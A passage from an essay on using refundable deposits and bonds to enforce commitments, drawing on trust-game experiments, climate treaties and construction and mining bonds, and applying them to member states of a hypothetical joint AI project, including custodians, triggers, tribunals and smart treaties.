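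Both groups had $20 and could lose at most $10, so the protection against loss doesn't explain the difference. First players may have taken the gift as a sign of honesty, or they may have wanted to repay a kindness. Any who took it as a sign of honesty were wrong, because Servátka and colleagues found no evidence that paying the deposit made second players return more. Second players didn't profit from paying the deposit. Those who paid it earned $18.00 on average, compared with $21.80 in the version without deposits, although the difference wasn't statistically significant.

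By contrast, Bracht and Feltovich's 6-point deposit made partners honest even though the investor received nothing if they cheated. A treaty could both deter cheating and compensate for it by giving a forfeited deposit to the members that the breach harmed. This would reassure members but increase the expropriation hazard. If it raised e from 0.05 to 0.10 in the earlier example, the largest acceptable deposit would fall from 1,250 to 769 billion dollars.

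### When a deposit is a sign of reliability

Williamson thought that a supplier could use a hostage to screen out unreliable buyers. Raub's extended model shows that this works only if posting the hostage costs a reliable player less than an unreliable one. In the model, unreliable players have an opportunity to cheat and reliable players don't, and only the player itself knows which type it is.

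An unreliable player can always imitate a reliable one after winning its partner's trust, so it gains at least as much from being trusted as a reliable player does. It can gain even more if the hostage is too small to deter cheating. Any hostage that a reliable player is willing to post is therefore attractive to an unreliable player too, unless the unreliable player loses more by posting it.

Raub's example is an employee who buys a house near a new job. Someone who expects an offer from another city gives up more by buying, because moving again would be expensive and the other employer would know it. Buying the house therefore suggests that the employee doesn't expect such an offer. A promise to repay training costs gives the employee a reason to stay, but it is a weaker signal unless someone who plans to leave would also give up more by making it.

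Governments in an AI project might differ in a similar way. A government secretly preparing its own programme would need its best chips, so locking them away would set it back more than it would a government with no such plans. Depositing chips might therefore reveal more about a state's intentions than depositing government bonds of equal value, because neither government needs bonds to build AI.

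A deposit can also reveal how likely a state is to break its promise involuntarily. In Raub's model, both types face the same risk of bad luck, but a government that expects to lose the next election to opponents of the project faces a greater risk than one with broad support. Suppose each must post 1,000 billion dollars in the earlier example, where membership is worth 100 billion. In the first year, errors and carrying costs would average 80 billion for a stable government with e at 0.05 and 130 billion for a fragile one with e at 0.10, so only the stable government would join. Joining would show the other members that it was stable, but it would give up four fifths of its gain to do so.

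Quek's *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* tested several kinds of costly signal relevant to international relations and found that each could make a signal more credible when its costs were high. One was "tying hands", where the sender would lose something by backing down later, as a state with a deposit at stake would. But people may read too much into a deposit. In Bracht and Feltovich's experiment, when partners chose to deposit 3 points although they could have deposited 6, only 23 per cent of investors invested, compared with 59 per cent when 3 was the maximum. Investment was also low, at 32 per cent, when a computer had imposed the 3 points, so the partner's choice does not seem to fully explain the difference.

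If a treaty requires every member to post the same deposit, posting it reveals little beyond a willingness to join on those terms. *Restoring trustworthiness after adverse events* (Nakayachi and Watabe, 2005) examined how people judge voluntary and compulsory hostages. In one experiment, 307 Japanese students read that a well-known restaurant chain had used chicken from a country with bird flu. Some read that the company had volunteered for outside inspections and promised to close if the inspectors found any deception. Others read that the government and consumer groups had pressed the company into accepting the same terms. A third group read about no such arrangement.

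The students rated the company's honesty and concern for its customers on a five-point scale before and after reading. The average rating fell by 0.86 points without a hostage, by 0.70 with a compulsory one and by only 0.02 with a voluntary one. But the students were equally willing to eat at the restaurant whether the hostage was voluntary or compulsory, so their better opinion of the company didn't necessarily change what they would do.

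Nakayachi and Watabe then tested behaviour with real money. Each of 44 students could give up to 500 yen to a stranger, who would take it to another room, have it tripled and either come back to share it or walk away. The stranger, who was working for the experimenters, left a wallet and phone behind as a hostage, voluntarily in half the cases and on the experimenter's orders in the other half. Students gave about the same amount either way. The experimenter then pretended there had been a mistake, returned the wallet and phone, and started the game again. Students who had seen the stranger volunteer now gave more than before, while those who had seen him follow orders gave less. A compulsory deposit in an AI project might similarly keep members committed while the custodian held it, but leave them with little trust in each other once it was returned.

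## Do refundable deposits work among many countries?

Most of the deposits described so far secured a promise between two parties, but a joint AI project would have several members, each depending on all the others. Economists have studied deposits among groups of countries mainly as a way to enforce climate treaties, which are prone to a version of the commitment problem called free riding.

### The free-rider problem

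Suppose ten identical countries can each cut their emissions at a cost of $100 billion. They share one climate, so each country's cut is worth $30 billion to every one of the ten, including the country that makes it. If all ten act, each pays $100 billion and gets $300 billion in benefits, a net gain of $200 billion. But a country's own cut brings it only $30 billion of those benefits, so it would be $70 billion better off not cutting, however many of the others do. If all ten reason this way, none of them will cut emissions.

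| Countries that cut | Gain for each country that cuts | Gain for each country that doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | $200 billion | – |
| 9 | $170 billion | $270 billion |
| 4 | $20 billion | $120 billion |
| 3 | –$10 billion | $90 billion |
| 0 | – | $0 |

A country can free-ride by signing a treaty and breaking it, or by never signing. The Kyoto Protocol, a climate treaty agreed in 1997, did little about countries that broke their promises. Its penalties weren't legally binding, and a country that ignored them faced no further punishment, according to *A credible compliance enforcement system for the climate regime* (Hovi, Greaker and colleagues, 2012), which proposes a system based on deposits instead.

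Free riding may not be the main obstacle to climate policy. Sprinz and Tørstad (2026), in *The Enduring Credibility Challenge of Long-Term Global Environmental Policy*, find that researchers are focusing less on free riding and more on conflicts over who gains and who pays. A government that drops a climate target to please its own coal miners is responding to a conflict at home, not exploiting its neighbours. A deposit would make dropping the target more expensive, but it wouldn't settle that conflict.

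### Gerber and Wichardt's two-stage mechanism

Gerber and Wichardt (2007), in *Providing Public Goods Without Strong Sanctioning Institutions*, propose a simple way to use deposits in a large group. In the first stage, each country decides whether to pay a deposit to a neutral institution, and everyone sees who has paid. The treaty takes effect only if every country has paid; otherwise, the institution returns the deposits. In the second stage, each country decides whether to make its promised contribution, and only those that contribute in full get their deposits back.

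The deposit has to satisfy the condition

d > (a − b)c

where d is the deposit, c is the contribution the country has promised, a is what each unit of contribution costs it, and b is what each unit is worth to it. This is the earlier rule that K must exceed T − R, applied to a public good. In the ten-country example, the full contribution costs a country $100 billion and brings it $30 billion, so the deposit must be more than $70 billion.

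Suppose the deposit is $80 billion. If the other nine countries cut their emissions, a country that breaks its promise gets $270 billion of benefits but loses its deposit, leaving it with $190 billion instead of the $200 billion it would have had by keeping its promise. Keeping the promise is still better if some of the others cheat, because cheating always saves $70 billion and costs $80 billion. So once every country has paid its deposit, none needs to trust the others in order to do its part.

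In the first stage, a country can foresee all this. If the other nine have paid, its refusal would cancel the treaty and cost it $200 billion. If another country has already refused, its decision makes no difference, since any deposit it pays will be refunded. Paying therefore never makes it worse off.

The mechanism can still fail. If two countries refuse, neither can save the treaty by changing its mind alone. The problem is worse if the institution keeps a small fee, because a country that pays into a failed treaty loses the fee. Gerber and Wichardt show that with the fee there are exactly two stable outcomes, in which either every country pays or none does. Each country will pay only if it is confident that all the others will.

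A country must also be able to afford the deposit and the contribution at the same time, a total of $180 billion in the example. Gerber and Wichardt suggest dividing an ambitious target into steps. If the ten countries made their cuts over ten years, each year's cut would cost $10 billion and need a deposit of just over $7 billion. A country could use each year's refund as its next deposit, so it would never need much more than $17 billion at once. But all ten would have to agree every year to continue, and any of them could end the treaty by refusing.

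A treaty with a fixed end date has another weakness. In its final year there is no future cooperation left to lose, so every member cheats. Since they will all cheat in the final year, they have nothing to lose by cheating the year before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier year. *Refundable Deposits* (Salizzoni, Mergoni Cecchelli and colleagues, 2026) proves that deposits paid in instalments can prevent this. In each period, the members see what everyone has done and then decide whether to add to their deposits. The intermediary holds the money until the end and returns it only if the members have kept to the agreement. Members don't have to commit to later instalments in advance, because at every stage each is better off paying, so only the intermediary has to be bound by the rules.

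Instalments are also cheaper than a single deposit at the start. For a government that values $100 today as much as $105 next year, depositing $300 billion now and getting it back without interest after 29 years would cost the equivalent of $227 billion today. Building up the same deposit in thirty yearly payments of $10 billion would cost about $89 billion. But little money is at stake early on, so a member that could profit from leaving an AI project after three instalments would forfeit only $30 billion.

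### Deposits in the laboratory

*Enforcing Compliance with Environmental Agreements in the Absence of Strong Institutions* (Cherry and McEvoy, 2013) tested a similar mechanism in the laboratory. Participants chose whether to join an agreement and pay a deposit. If enough of them joined, the members decided how much to contribute to a public good, and those who kept their commitments got their deposits back. If too few joined, the members got their deposits back immediately and everyone played an ordinary public goods game.

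Groups achieved nearly all the possible gains from cooperation when the agreement required everyone to join. The deposits worked far less well when it required only some members to join, and sometimes disrupted cooperation.

Partial membership is harder. Suppose a treaty among the ten countries takes effect once four have joined. Each member then gains $20 billion, while each of the six outsiders gains $120 billion. Every country would rather be an outsider, so they may all wait for someone else to join. Even if the treaty takes effect, the ten countries gain a total of $800 billion instead of $2,000 billion. The deposits hold the four members to their promises but give the other six no reason to join.

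Another experiment suggests that full participation matters greatly in itself. In *On the Formation of Coalitions to Provide Public Goods*, Dannenberg, Lange and Sturm confirmed economists' pessimistic predictions about voluntary coalitions. But when all players had to negotiate and settle on the lowest common denominator, they often came close to the best possible result. States are harder to bring together than these players were, because nobody can require them to take part.

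Governments are often unsure how much they will gain from a treaty. Cherry and McEvoy (2017), in *Refundable Deposits as Enforcement Mechanisms in Cooperative Agreements*, found that an agreement with deposits remained highly effective when the benefits of the public good were uncertain. Their results also suggest that deposits can help even when they are too small to deter cheating. Cherry and McEvoy think paying a deposit helps people coordinate. Many people will contribute to a common cause if they expect others to, and seeing everyone pay a deposit may give them that expectation.

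This seems to conflict with Bracht and Feltovich's experiment, in which a deposit smaller than the gain from cheating made partners no more honest. The difference may be that their partners moved last. A partner already knew that the investor had trusted him, so he had nobody left to coordinate with and only had to decide whether to keep the money. Members of an AI project might still need to coordinate when they decide how many chips to contribute, but a member with the finished model within reach might be in the same position as those partners.

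Even an agreement that penalises every broken promise can achieve little if its members promise little. Del Ponte, Masiliūnas and Lim (2025), in *Decentralized voluntary agreements do not reduce emissions in a climate change experiment*, let participants pledge emissions targets, which the group approved by majority vote. In some versions, participants who missed their targets paid a financial penalty. Most people joined the agreements and met their pledges, but they had pledged so little that emissions didn't fall. Governments that stood to lose large deposits might also be cautious about what they promised. If the members of an AI project would forfeit their deposits for running rival programmes, they might define "rival programme" narrowly enough to exclude all their own programmes.

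### Would the other countries really give up?

In Gerber and Wichardt's mechanism, a country pays its deposit because the treaty would collapse if it refused. Gersbach, Hummel and Winkler (2021), in *Long-Term Climate Treaties with a Refunding Club*, don't believe the other countries would let the treaty collapse. If one of the ten countries refuses, the remaining nine will probably go ahead without it, because each gains $170 billion by doing so and nothing by giving up. The country that refused then gains $270 billion instead of $200 billion, so others may refuse too.

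Gersbach and colleagues point out that when the United States announced that it would withdraw from the Paris Agreement, the 2015 climate treaty, almost all the other countries declared that they would stay. This is suggestive, but the agreement doesn't penalise governments that miss their targets, so the others risked little by staying. They might have been less willing to stay if it had meant making expensive emissions cuts backed by large deposits.

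The threat to give up is believable if the treaty would be worthless without the missing country. This is true of a treaty among four of the ten countries, because if one left, the other three would each lose $10 billion by carrying on. But four countries make only 40 per cent of the cuts that all ten could make. A treaty among all ten would achieve much more, but it would still be worth keeping if any one member left.

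### The refunding club

Gersbach and colleagues therefore look for a scheme that doesn't need every country to join. Countries that join their "refunding club" pay an initial fee into a fund, which invests the money. Each year the fund pays out a set amount, and each member's share depends on how much it has cut its emissions compared with the other members. The formula also gives each country a weight, to allow for differences such as the cost of cutting emissions. A country that leaves loses its claim to future refunds.

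Suppose the fund pays out $10 billion in a year and all members have equal weights. A country that made 40 million of the club's 100 million tonnes of cuts would receive $4 billion. If it had cut only 20 million tonnes, the club's total would have been 80 million, and the country would have received a quarter of the fund's payout, or $2.5 billion. The designers set the payments so that, once a member reaches its target, cutting slightly less would save it no more than it would lose in refunds and extra climate damage.

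An ordinary deposit requires somebody to decide whether a state has broken its promise, and a state that narrowly misses its target may lose its whole deposit. The refunding club needs only a measurement of each country's emissions, and a country that falls slightly short loses only a small part of its refund. The club can also base its fees on wealth or past emissions, because a member's incentive to cut emissions depends on the refunds it can still earn, not on what it paid to join.

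The scheme gives members a reason to comply, but countries may still prefer to stay outside and benefit from the members' emission cuts. Gersbach and colleagues address this by making the treaty less ambitious. In their model, the club counts only a fraction of the harm that its members' emissions do to one another, rather than all of it. Members then make smaller cuts, so countries have less to gain by staying out.

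Using a simplified twelve-region model based on William Nordhaus's RICE-2010 climate model, they estimated that a worldwide club could count at most 26.6 per cent of the harm before some region would do better outside it. At that level, temperatures would rise by about 2.4°C above pre-industrial levels, compared with 3.1°C without cooperation and 1.7 to 1.8°C under the best joint policy. The club would close about half the gap in cumulative emissions between no cooperation and the best policy, but would miss the 2°C target.

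The fund would need $2.64 trillion at the start, which is exactly the total that the regions could pay without preferring to stay out. China would pay up to $576 billion and receive refunds worth $756 billion in present value. Africa would pay up to $223 billion and receive $115 billion, but it would also benefit from reduced warming. Refunds would start at $19 billion a year, peak at $797 billion in 2075 and end by 2115.

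Gersbach and colleagues put the fund at 0.326 per cent of world GDP in 2015, and summarise the requirement as less than 0.5 per cent. These percentages make the fund look smaller than it is. Their figures for yearly refunds imply that world GDP was about $81 trillion, so the $2.64 trillion fund would be about 3.3 per cent of one year's output. They seem to have divided the fund by ten years of output, because each period in the model lasts a decade. They also describe the calculation as an illustration of the likely order of magnitude, since the model is so simple.

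To achieve more than this modest club could, they suggest that ten to twenty of the largest emitters agree that the whole scheme fails if any of them defects. Smaller and poorer countries could join later. This brings back the threat they criticised in Gerber and Wichardt's mechanism, although it is more believable if the missing country is China rather than Luxembourg.

Members could also pay their fees in instalments, but then they would be tempted to stay out each time a payment was due. If they borrowed the fee from the fund, they might later owe it more than they received in refunds and would then have little reason to remain.

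### Deposits as a signal

McEvoy (2013), in *Enforcing compliance with international environmental agreements using a deposit-refund system*, argues that treaty enforcement has to be effective, meaning the penalty is large enough to deter cheating, and credible, meaning the penalty will actually be imposed. McEvoy regards deposits as promising on both counts and examines how imperfect monitoring, uncertainty, partial participation and reputation affect them. In the ten-country example, if a country that cheated had only a 50 per cent chance of losing its deposit, the deposit would have to exceed $140 billion instead of $70 billion. If cheating would also certainly cost the country $20 billion in lost trade, a deposit of just over $100 billion would be enough.

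The legal scholar Bryan Druzin thinks a deposit matters less as a penalty than as a signal to other governments. *The Parched Earth of Cooperation* (Druzin 2016) proposes a Commons Management Fund, which could operate under the United Nations. Any group of states could register a treaty with the fund and pay deposits, which he says would have to be very large. The fund would investigate alleged breaches, deduct money for minor ones and keep the whole deposit for serious ones. Otherwise it would return the money with interest when the treaty ended. In one version, other members would receive the forfeited money, which would encourage them to watch for breaches. Deposits could be set as a percentage of GDP so that poor countries could take part.

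Druzin assumes that governments sign environmental treaties because they want to comply. In his view, they overuse a shared resource mainly because they expect others to do so. His example is Lake Tanganyika, which four African countries share and are depleting through overfishing and pollution. If each government could show it was serious by paying a large deposit, the others would have less reason to overuse the lake. He therefore thinks that any deposit is better than none, and that a government's reluctance to pay would reveal its lack of commitment.

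This would work well if fear were the only problem, but Druzin also describes the lake as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country gains by overusing it whatever the others do. In the ten-country example, a government certain that the other nine would cut their emissions could still gain $70 billion by not cutting its own. Reassurance doesn't remove that temptation, and too small a deposit may only encourage governments to trust a partner that intends to cheat.

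Druzin also overestimated how fragile treaties are. He warned in 2016 that even a few departures from the Paris Agreement would probably cause its total collapse, but the reaction to the American withdrawal that Gersbach and colleagues describe suggests otherwise.

He expects some readers to object that governments would never pay such large deposits. There is a little evidence that enforcement doesn't deter governments. Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues found that countries don't appear to avoid treaties with monitoring and enforcement provisions, and that offers of assistance make them more likely to join (*Is There a "Depth versus Participation" Dilemma in International Cooperation?*, 2013). But as Druzin notes, most treaties have no strong enforcement, so their finding doesn't show how governments would respond to a demand for billions of dollars in advance.

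### From climate treaties to a joint AI project

Free-riding by staying out would be easier to prevent in a joint AI project than in a climate treaty. A country that refuses to join a climate treaty still benefits from the cooler climate, but an AI project could deny outsiders access to its models. That would make refusing to join much less attractive, and members wouldn't have to threaten to abandon the project to recruit one more country.

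That threat would be believable only for members the project couldn't replace. Forethought's project could hardly go ahead without the United States, its majority shareholder, but the other founders could probably manage without New Zealand. An all-or-nothing rule would therefore put little pressure on New Zealand to pay a deposit, although New Zealand might use the rule to delay the project while bargaining for better terms.

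A promise not to build rival AI systems is more like a climate treaty. If most countries slow down to make AI safer, a country that doesn't benefits from their caution and may also overtake them. Forethought proposes giving equity in the project to countries that make this promise. Paying out that equity gradually, for as long as a country kept its promise, would work somewhat like a refunding club.

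Refunds could also encourage members to keep supplying chips, electricity and researchers. Like emissions cuts, these contributions can rise or fall a little each year, and other members can measure the change. The project could return part of each deposit in proportion to the computing power that a member supplied. A member that fell behind would lose some of its deposit, and nobody would have to decide whether it had broken the treaty.

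Copying the model differs from missing an emissions target because a member needs to copy it only once. A country that misses its target for a year can make up for it later, and the others can watch its progress. Once a member has copied the model's weights, it can't partly undo the copying, and it may no longer care about next year's refund.

The gain from cheating is also harder to limit in a joint AI project. In the ten-country example, a country that breaks its promise saves the $70 billion its own cut would have cost, however much the others have done. But a member that takes an AI model gets the product of everyone's work, so its gain grows as the others contribute more, and a deposit based on its own contribution could soon be much too small.

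A refunding club returns members' deposits as they do their work, and in the climate model the fund is empty once they have stopped emitting. Members of an AI project, however, may gain the most from leaving at the end, when the AI model is finished. If the project returned deposits steadily over ten years, a member could contribute for nine years, collect nine years of refunds, and leave with the AI model in the tenth.

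## Who would hold a state's bond and decide that it is forfeited?

In the laboratory, a computer held the deposits and took them only from people who cheated. Governments would have to rely on institutions run by people, some of whom would gain from a wrong decision. Construction and mining companies already post bonds under these conditions.

### How bonds work in construction

Suppose a city hires a contractor to build a bridge for $100 million, and a guarantor, known as the surety, backs the contractor with a bond. If the contractor abandons the job, the city "calls" the bond, and the surety pays the city up to the amount of the bond.

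That amount varies widely. For federal construction contracts above $150,000, the US Code of Federal Regulations (2021) requires a bond for the full price unless the official in charge accepts less. *Conditions of Contract and Contract Forms* (2020), a Malawian government contract, requires only 8 per cent of the price. The city's bond would be $100 million under the first rule and $8 million under the second. Either amount may be enough to deter the contractor from leaving, because the contractor can't take the bridge.

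The parties also have to choose what the city must show before it gets the money. According to *Bond Calls*, a guide by the law firm Vinson & Elkins, the surety must pay an on-demand bond when it receives a written demand in the right form, unless there is fraud. With a conditional bond, the city generally has to provide evidence that the contractor has defaulted.

The lawyers Brown and Ang describe on-demand bonds as a substitute for cash in hand. They are riskier for the bank, so they cost more, and only larger and more creditworthy contractors can get them. The law firm Pinsent Masons says on-demand bonds are less common in Britain than on large international projects, where the parties want quick access to cash across borders.

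### Calls in bad faith

An on-demand bond lets a dishonest employer take the money from a contractor who has done nothing wrong. The English judge Lord Denning held that the bank is not concerned with whether the contractor has defaulted. The International Bar Association's *Performance bonds and risk transfer in construction* describes a South African case in which a joint venture tried to stop a payment and lost, even though arbitration over the underlying dispute was still under way.

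An employer that is short of money may be tempted to call a bond in bad faith. Meade, Calvert and Swarbrick, in *Performance Bonds*, note that a call can bring in cash quickly and relieve pressure on a struggling project. They also say that employers have historically been reluctant to call these bonds, though this is the impression of practising lawyers. Firm figures on bad-faith calls would be hard to collect, because an employer making one will also say that the contractor defaulted.

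In Singapore, a contractor can ask a judge to block a call that is fraudulent or unconscionable, according to SingaporeLegalAdvice's *Calls on Performance Bonds in Construction Disputes*. A call is fraudulent if the developer didn't honestly believe there had been a breach. Unconscionable calls include those that are unfair or made in bad faith. A judge might therefore allow a call by a developer who is honestly mistaken.

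Between states, there might be no judge to block a dishonest call on the bond. The members of an AI project would also need quick payment less than a city does and could wait for proof, because the custodian would already have the money. States would therefore do better with a deposit that they forfeit only on proof of default.

### Clean-up bonds that were too small

Coal companies in the United States must restore the land they mine, and must provide a bond or other security large enough to pay for the government to do the work if they don't. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reports in *Coal Mine Reclamation* (2018) that companies forfeited more than 450 of these securities between July 2007 and June 2016. The money covered the cost of restoring the land in 52 per cent of cases and fell short in 22 per cent. Officials didn't yet know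 the result in the other 26 per cent. About three in ten of the securities with a known result were therefore too small, but GAO didn't collect figures on the size of the shortfalls.

Officials gave GAO several explanations. Some companies had departed from the mining plan used to calculate the bond, and some mines had caused water pollution that nobody had allowed for. Regulators can ask for more money when costs rise, but by then the company may be unable to pay. One company in Utah stopped mining in 2012 and went bankrupt in 2013. In 2014, the state's regulator asked it to add about $195,000 to its $445,000 security, but it never paid the extra amount.

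The gap is much larger in the Canadian province of Alberta. *The 2025 Mine Financial Security Program Update* (Yewchuk and Olszynski, 2025) reports that the province held C$2.6 billion in September 2025 against an official clean-up estimate of C$52.7 billion, or about 5 per cent. In the following year it collected just over C$2 billion more from two oil sands operators, but the estimate rose by C$3 billion, according to *The 2026 Mine Financial Security Program Update* (Yewchuk, 2026).

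Alberta lets a company post very little security while its mine has at least 15 years of reserves left, those reserves are worth at least three times the clean-up cost, and restoration is on schedule. Yewchuk and Olszynski expect this system to fail if oil prices drop rapidly. The reserves would then lose value just when the companies had the least cash to post instead.

An AI project would make a similar mistake if it accepted a member's shares in the project instead of a separate deposit. The shares might be valuable while everyone stayed. But if a large member left with the model and began to compete, the shares' value could collapse, and the member would lose little by forfeiting them.

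About 12 per cent of the security that American coal regulators held in 2017 consisted of "self-bonds", in which a company simply promises to pay. Three of the largest American coal companies filed for bankruptcy in 2015 and 2016, and GAO recommended that Congress consider ending the practice. GAO reports that Congress had not done so as of February 2026. A government would be offering a self-bond if it promised to pay a penalty without depositing anything, or if it deposited bonds it had issued itself, because it could refuse to honour them after leaving the project.

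Whoever holds a bond needs good records to know whether it is large enough. GAO found that in 2018 the US Forest Service couldn't tell whether the $251 million it held for other kinds of mines was enough, because the relevant information was in more than 500 paper files. The members of an AI project would need a current estimate of what each could gain by leaving, which might change with every new model. They could require members to pay any increase in their deposits before training of a new model began. If they waited until the model was finished, a member planning to leave with it would have no reason to pay.

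### Choosing a custodian

The custodian can hold the money and follow instructions from a separate body that decides whether a state has broken the treaty. The custodian then needs to be secure and obedient, and the other body needs to be impartial and technically competent.

The United States, as the majority shareholder in Forethought's plan, could easily hold the other members' deposits, but it could then expropriate them. It could also take back its own deposit. A private bank would be more neutral, but its home government could order it to freeze or release the money. The bank would therefore need to be outside the members' territory, and the treaty would have to deal with the legal immunity of state assets in the bank's country.

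The central bank of a country outside the project is another possibility. Lehmann (2025), in *Smart treaties*, mentions the account set up under the 1981 Algiers Accords, which shows that a third party can hold money between hostile states. But the outside country might not be neutral, since it might want access to the project's AI models or hope that the members would quarrel. An international institution could also hold the deposits, although the project's members might have seats on its board.

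The members could reduce these risks by using several custodians. Suppose a state must have at least 80 billion dollars at stake. It could deposit 40 billion with each of three custodians in different countries. If one of them gave in to pressure and returned the money, the state would still have 80 billion to lose. The larger deposit would raise the state's carrying costs by half, and a dishonest custodian could still steal 40 billion.

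### Choosing a trigger

A trigger should be easy to observe and closely related to the harm the members want to prevent, but the most harmful acts are often the hardest to observe.

| Trigger | How the members would find out | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of withdrawal | The state tells them | A state that defects can leave without giving notice |
| Parallel national programme | Inspections, satellite images or chip purchases | Ordinary research can look like a rival programme |
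| Removal of model weights | Access records, or a copy found elsewhere | The government may not be responsible |
| Refusal of an inspection | The inspectors report it | The state may have other secrets to protect |

The custodian could hardly be mistaken about whether a state has given notice of withdrawal, since the state itself writes the notice. But if the state forfeits its deposit by giving notice, it has little reason to leave lawfully. The treaty could instead have the custodian keep the deposit for a period after a lawful withdrawal, say two years, and return it if no evidence emerged that the state had taken the weights.

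A ban on parallel programmes would have to define a programme. The treaty might prohibit training runs outside the project that use more than a certain amount of computing power. A government could then divide a large run into smaller ones, or describe it as a weather model. A lower threshold would catch more of these evasions, but it would also restrict universities and companies with no intention of competing.

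Removing the weights is closest to the harm, but it is hard to prove that a government did it. Refusing an inspection is much easier to prove. Regulators must inspect active American coal mines every month on average, with a complete inspection each quarter, and an AI project could adopt a similar schedule. A member with something to hide would have to let the inspectors in or lose its deposit. The inspectors might still miss a copy of the weights, because it could fit on equipment small enough to hide.

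### Who would decide, and how quickly?

The United States would have 52 per cent of the votes in Forethought's plan. If a simple majority could declare a breach, it could take any other member's deposit and protect its own. If a breach required two thirds of the votes, it could still protect its own deposit. A fair vote would have to exclude the accused member, but the remaining members might receive the forfeited money.

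A standing tribunal would be safer. The member states could appoint, say, seven judges and technical experts before anyone posted a deposit, so that nobody could choose them with a particular dispute in mind. Inspectors would gather the evidence, the accused state would respond, and five of the seven would have to agree before the custodian could pay out.

A tribunal's ruling would take longer than a bank's payment on demand, but the tribunal could act in two steps. Within a few days of a serious accusation, it could order the custodian to suspend any refund. It could then take perhaps three months to decide whether the state had forfeited the money. The wait would weaken deterrence only slightly, as long as the state couldn't recover its deposit in the meantime.

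The treaty would also have to specify what happens to the deposit if the tribunal can't reach a decision. If the state got its deposit back, it would have a reason to obstruct the investigation. If it lost the deposit, its rivals would have a reason to make accusations that it couldn't disprove. One solution is to return the deposit unless the state has refused to let the inspectors examine something specific.

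### How an ambiguous clause could punish the wrong state

Suppose the treaty contains this clause: "A member forfeits its deposit if inspectors find a copy of the project's model weights on its territory outside an approved site." The clause seems clear and avoids any argument about the government's intentions.

Suppose South Korea hosts one of the project's data centres. A flood threatens the building, and the company that runs it moves the encrypted backups to a commercial data centre in the next city without telling the government or the project. Inspectors find the backups six weeks later. South Korea can't decrypt them without the agreement of two thirds of the founders.

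Suppose an encrypted file of the model's weights is moved to an unapproved site in South Korea. The government didn't know about the move and has gained nothing from it, but the file arguably counts as a copy of the weights outside an approved site. If South Korea's deposit is 80 billion dollars and the treaty divides it equally among the other eight founders, each would receive 10 billion. If those founders decide the case, each has a financial incentive to count the encrypted file as a copy. If the custodian pays as soon as it receives the inspectors' report, South Korea will have to ask eight governments to give the money back.

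A better clause might read: "A member forfeits its deposit if its government, or anyone acting on the government's instructions, keeps a usable copy of the weights outside an approved site, or if the government fails to surrender any other copy within 72 hours of a request." South Korea could hand over the backups and keep its deposit. But a dishonest government could give its instructions in secret, or use the 72 hours to make another copy.

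The earlier model shows how these effects might balance out. Suppose the gain from membership is 100 billion dollars and the carrying cost is 3 per cent. The first clause catches 90 per cent of defectors but wrongly punishes a loyal member 10 per cent of the time. The second catches only 70 per cent but lowers the chance of wrongful punishment to 2 per cent.

| | First clause | Second clause |
|---|---|---|
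| Smallest deposit that deters a gain from leaving of 60 billion | 75 billion | 88 billion |
| Largest deposit the state accepts | 769 billion | 2,000 billion |
| Largest gain from leaving that an acceptable deposit can deter | 615 billion | 1,360 billion |

With these invented figures, the narrower clause requires a slightly larger deposit to deter a small temptation, but it can deter a much larger temptation because loyal members are willing to risk more. This advantage would disappear if the second clause caught fewer than about a third of defectors.

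### Where should the money go?

Paying a forfeited deposit to the other members compensates them for the breach, but it also gives them a reason to conclude that a breach occurred. Destroying the money or giving it to outsiders removes that reason but leaves the members uncompensated.

An impartial tribunal would reduce the temptation, because members could no longer award themselves the money, but they could still exaggerate their evidence or pressure the judges. The treaty could require an accuser to post a smaller deposit, which it would lose if the tribunal found that it had acted in bad faith. If this deposit were too large, members might hesitate to report real breaches, especially when the evidence was incomplete.

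One proposal for climate policy would give the money to outsiders. In *Fully-automated liberalism*, Reinsberg (2020) imagines that President Obama had staked money on the Paris Agreement. When the United States withdrew, its deposit would have gone to the Green Climate Fund for projects that help countries adapt to climate change. Reinsberg suggests that this could have fully offset the effect of the withdrawal, although the deposit would have had to be as large as the harm.

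An outside recipient might also make it harder for a defector to recover its deposit by offering its former partners access to the model. If the treaty had already promised the money to a global health fund, the partners couldn't agree to return it without the fund's consent. But the fund would gain from a finding of breach, so it should have no role in the investigation. And if the partners received nothing, they might not bother to pursue a difficult case.

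Destroying money also wastes little. If a government deposits dollars and the custodian cancels them, no buildings or machines disappear, and the government's loss is roughly matched by small gains to everyone else who holds dollars or pays US taxes. The United States would have to deposit something else, such as gold or foreign currency, because it would lose little by forfeiting dollars that it could create again.

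The mining bonds suggest a compromise. When a coal company forfeits its bond, the regulator has to spend the money on restoring the land. An AI project could use a forfeited deposit to repair the damage from a breach, for example by replacing seized chips or improving security at the remaining data centres. Any money left over would go to outsiders. The members would get some compensation, but they would gain little by inventing a breach, because there would be no damage to repair. They might still exaggerate a real loss, and some losses, such as a lost lead over rivals, would be very hard to value.

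### Smart treaties

Reinsberg proposes using computer programs to enforce agreements between states. A "smart contract" is a program that carries out instructions when certain conditions are met. It is stored on a blockchain, a record shared across many computers that is very difficult for any one participant to alter. Under what Lehmann calls a "smart treaty", governments would place deposits in such a program, which would automatically take the deposit of any government that broke its promise.

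Reinsberg thinks this would make promises more credible because no government or official would have to decide whether to impose the penalty. A new government would inherit its predecessor's deposit and lose it if it abandoned the treaty. The program could also take effect only once enough states had joined, so that early members wouldn't be left exposed.

The program would need data on events outside the blockchain. Reinsberg suggests using satellite images, internet-connected sensors and prediction markets, in which people bet on whether an event has occurred. He accepts that full automation works only when the program can evaluate the conditions unambiguously, and that some kinds of information would still require trusted third parties. He also expects powerful states to stay out or to make only trivial promises.

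Lehmann argues that very little of a smart treaty's enforcement would be automatic. Someone still has to establish what happened before a prediction market can be settled. If the market treats its own final price as the truth, a state with hundreds of billions of dollars at stake could afford to manipulate it. If a sensor decides the outcome, everyone has to trust whoever controls the sensor, and a fault could trigger a payment. The states must also deposit the money in the program beforehand, so Lehmann concludes that a smart treaty is essentially an escrow account on a blockchain.

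This part of the reply is convincing for the triggers that matter most in an AI project. No program can work out from a blockchain whether South Korea's government ordered the transfer of a backup. With the first clause in the example, automatic enforcement would only have made the wrongful forfeiture happen sooner. Lehmann's argument is weaker for a formal notice of withdrawal, which a government could submit on the blockchain. A program could detect such a notice without an arbiter, but it is also the trigger people are least likely to dispute.

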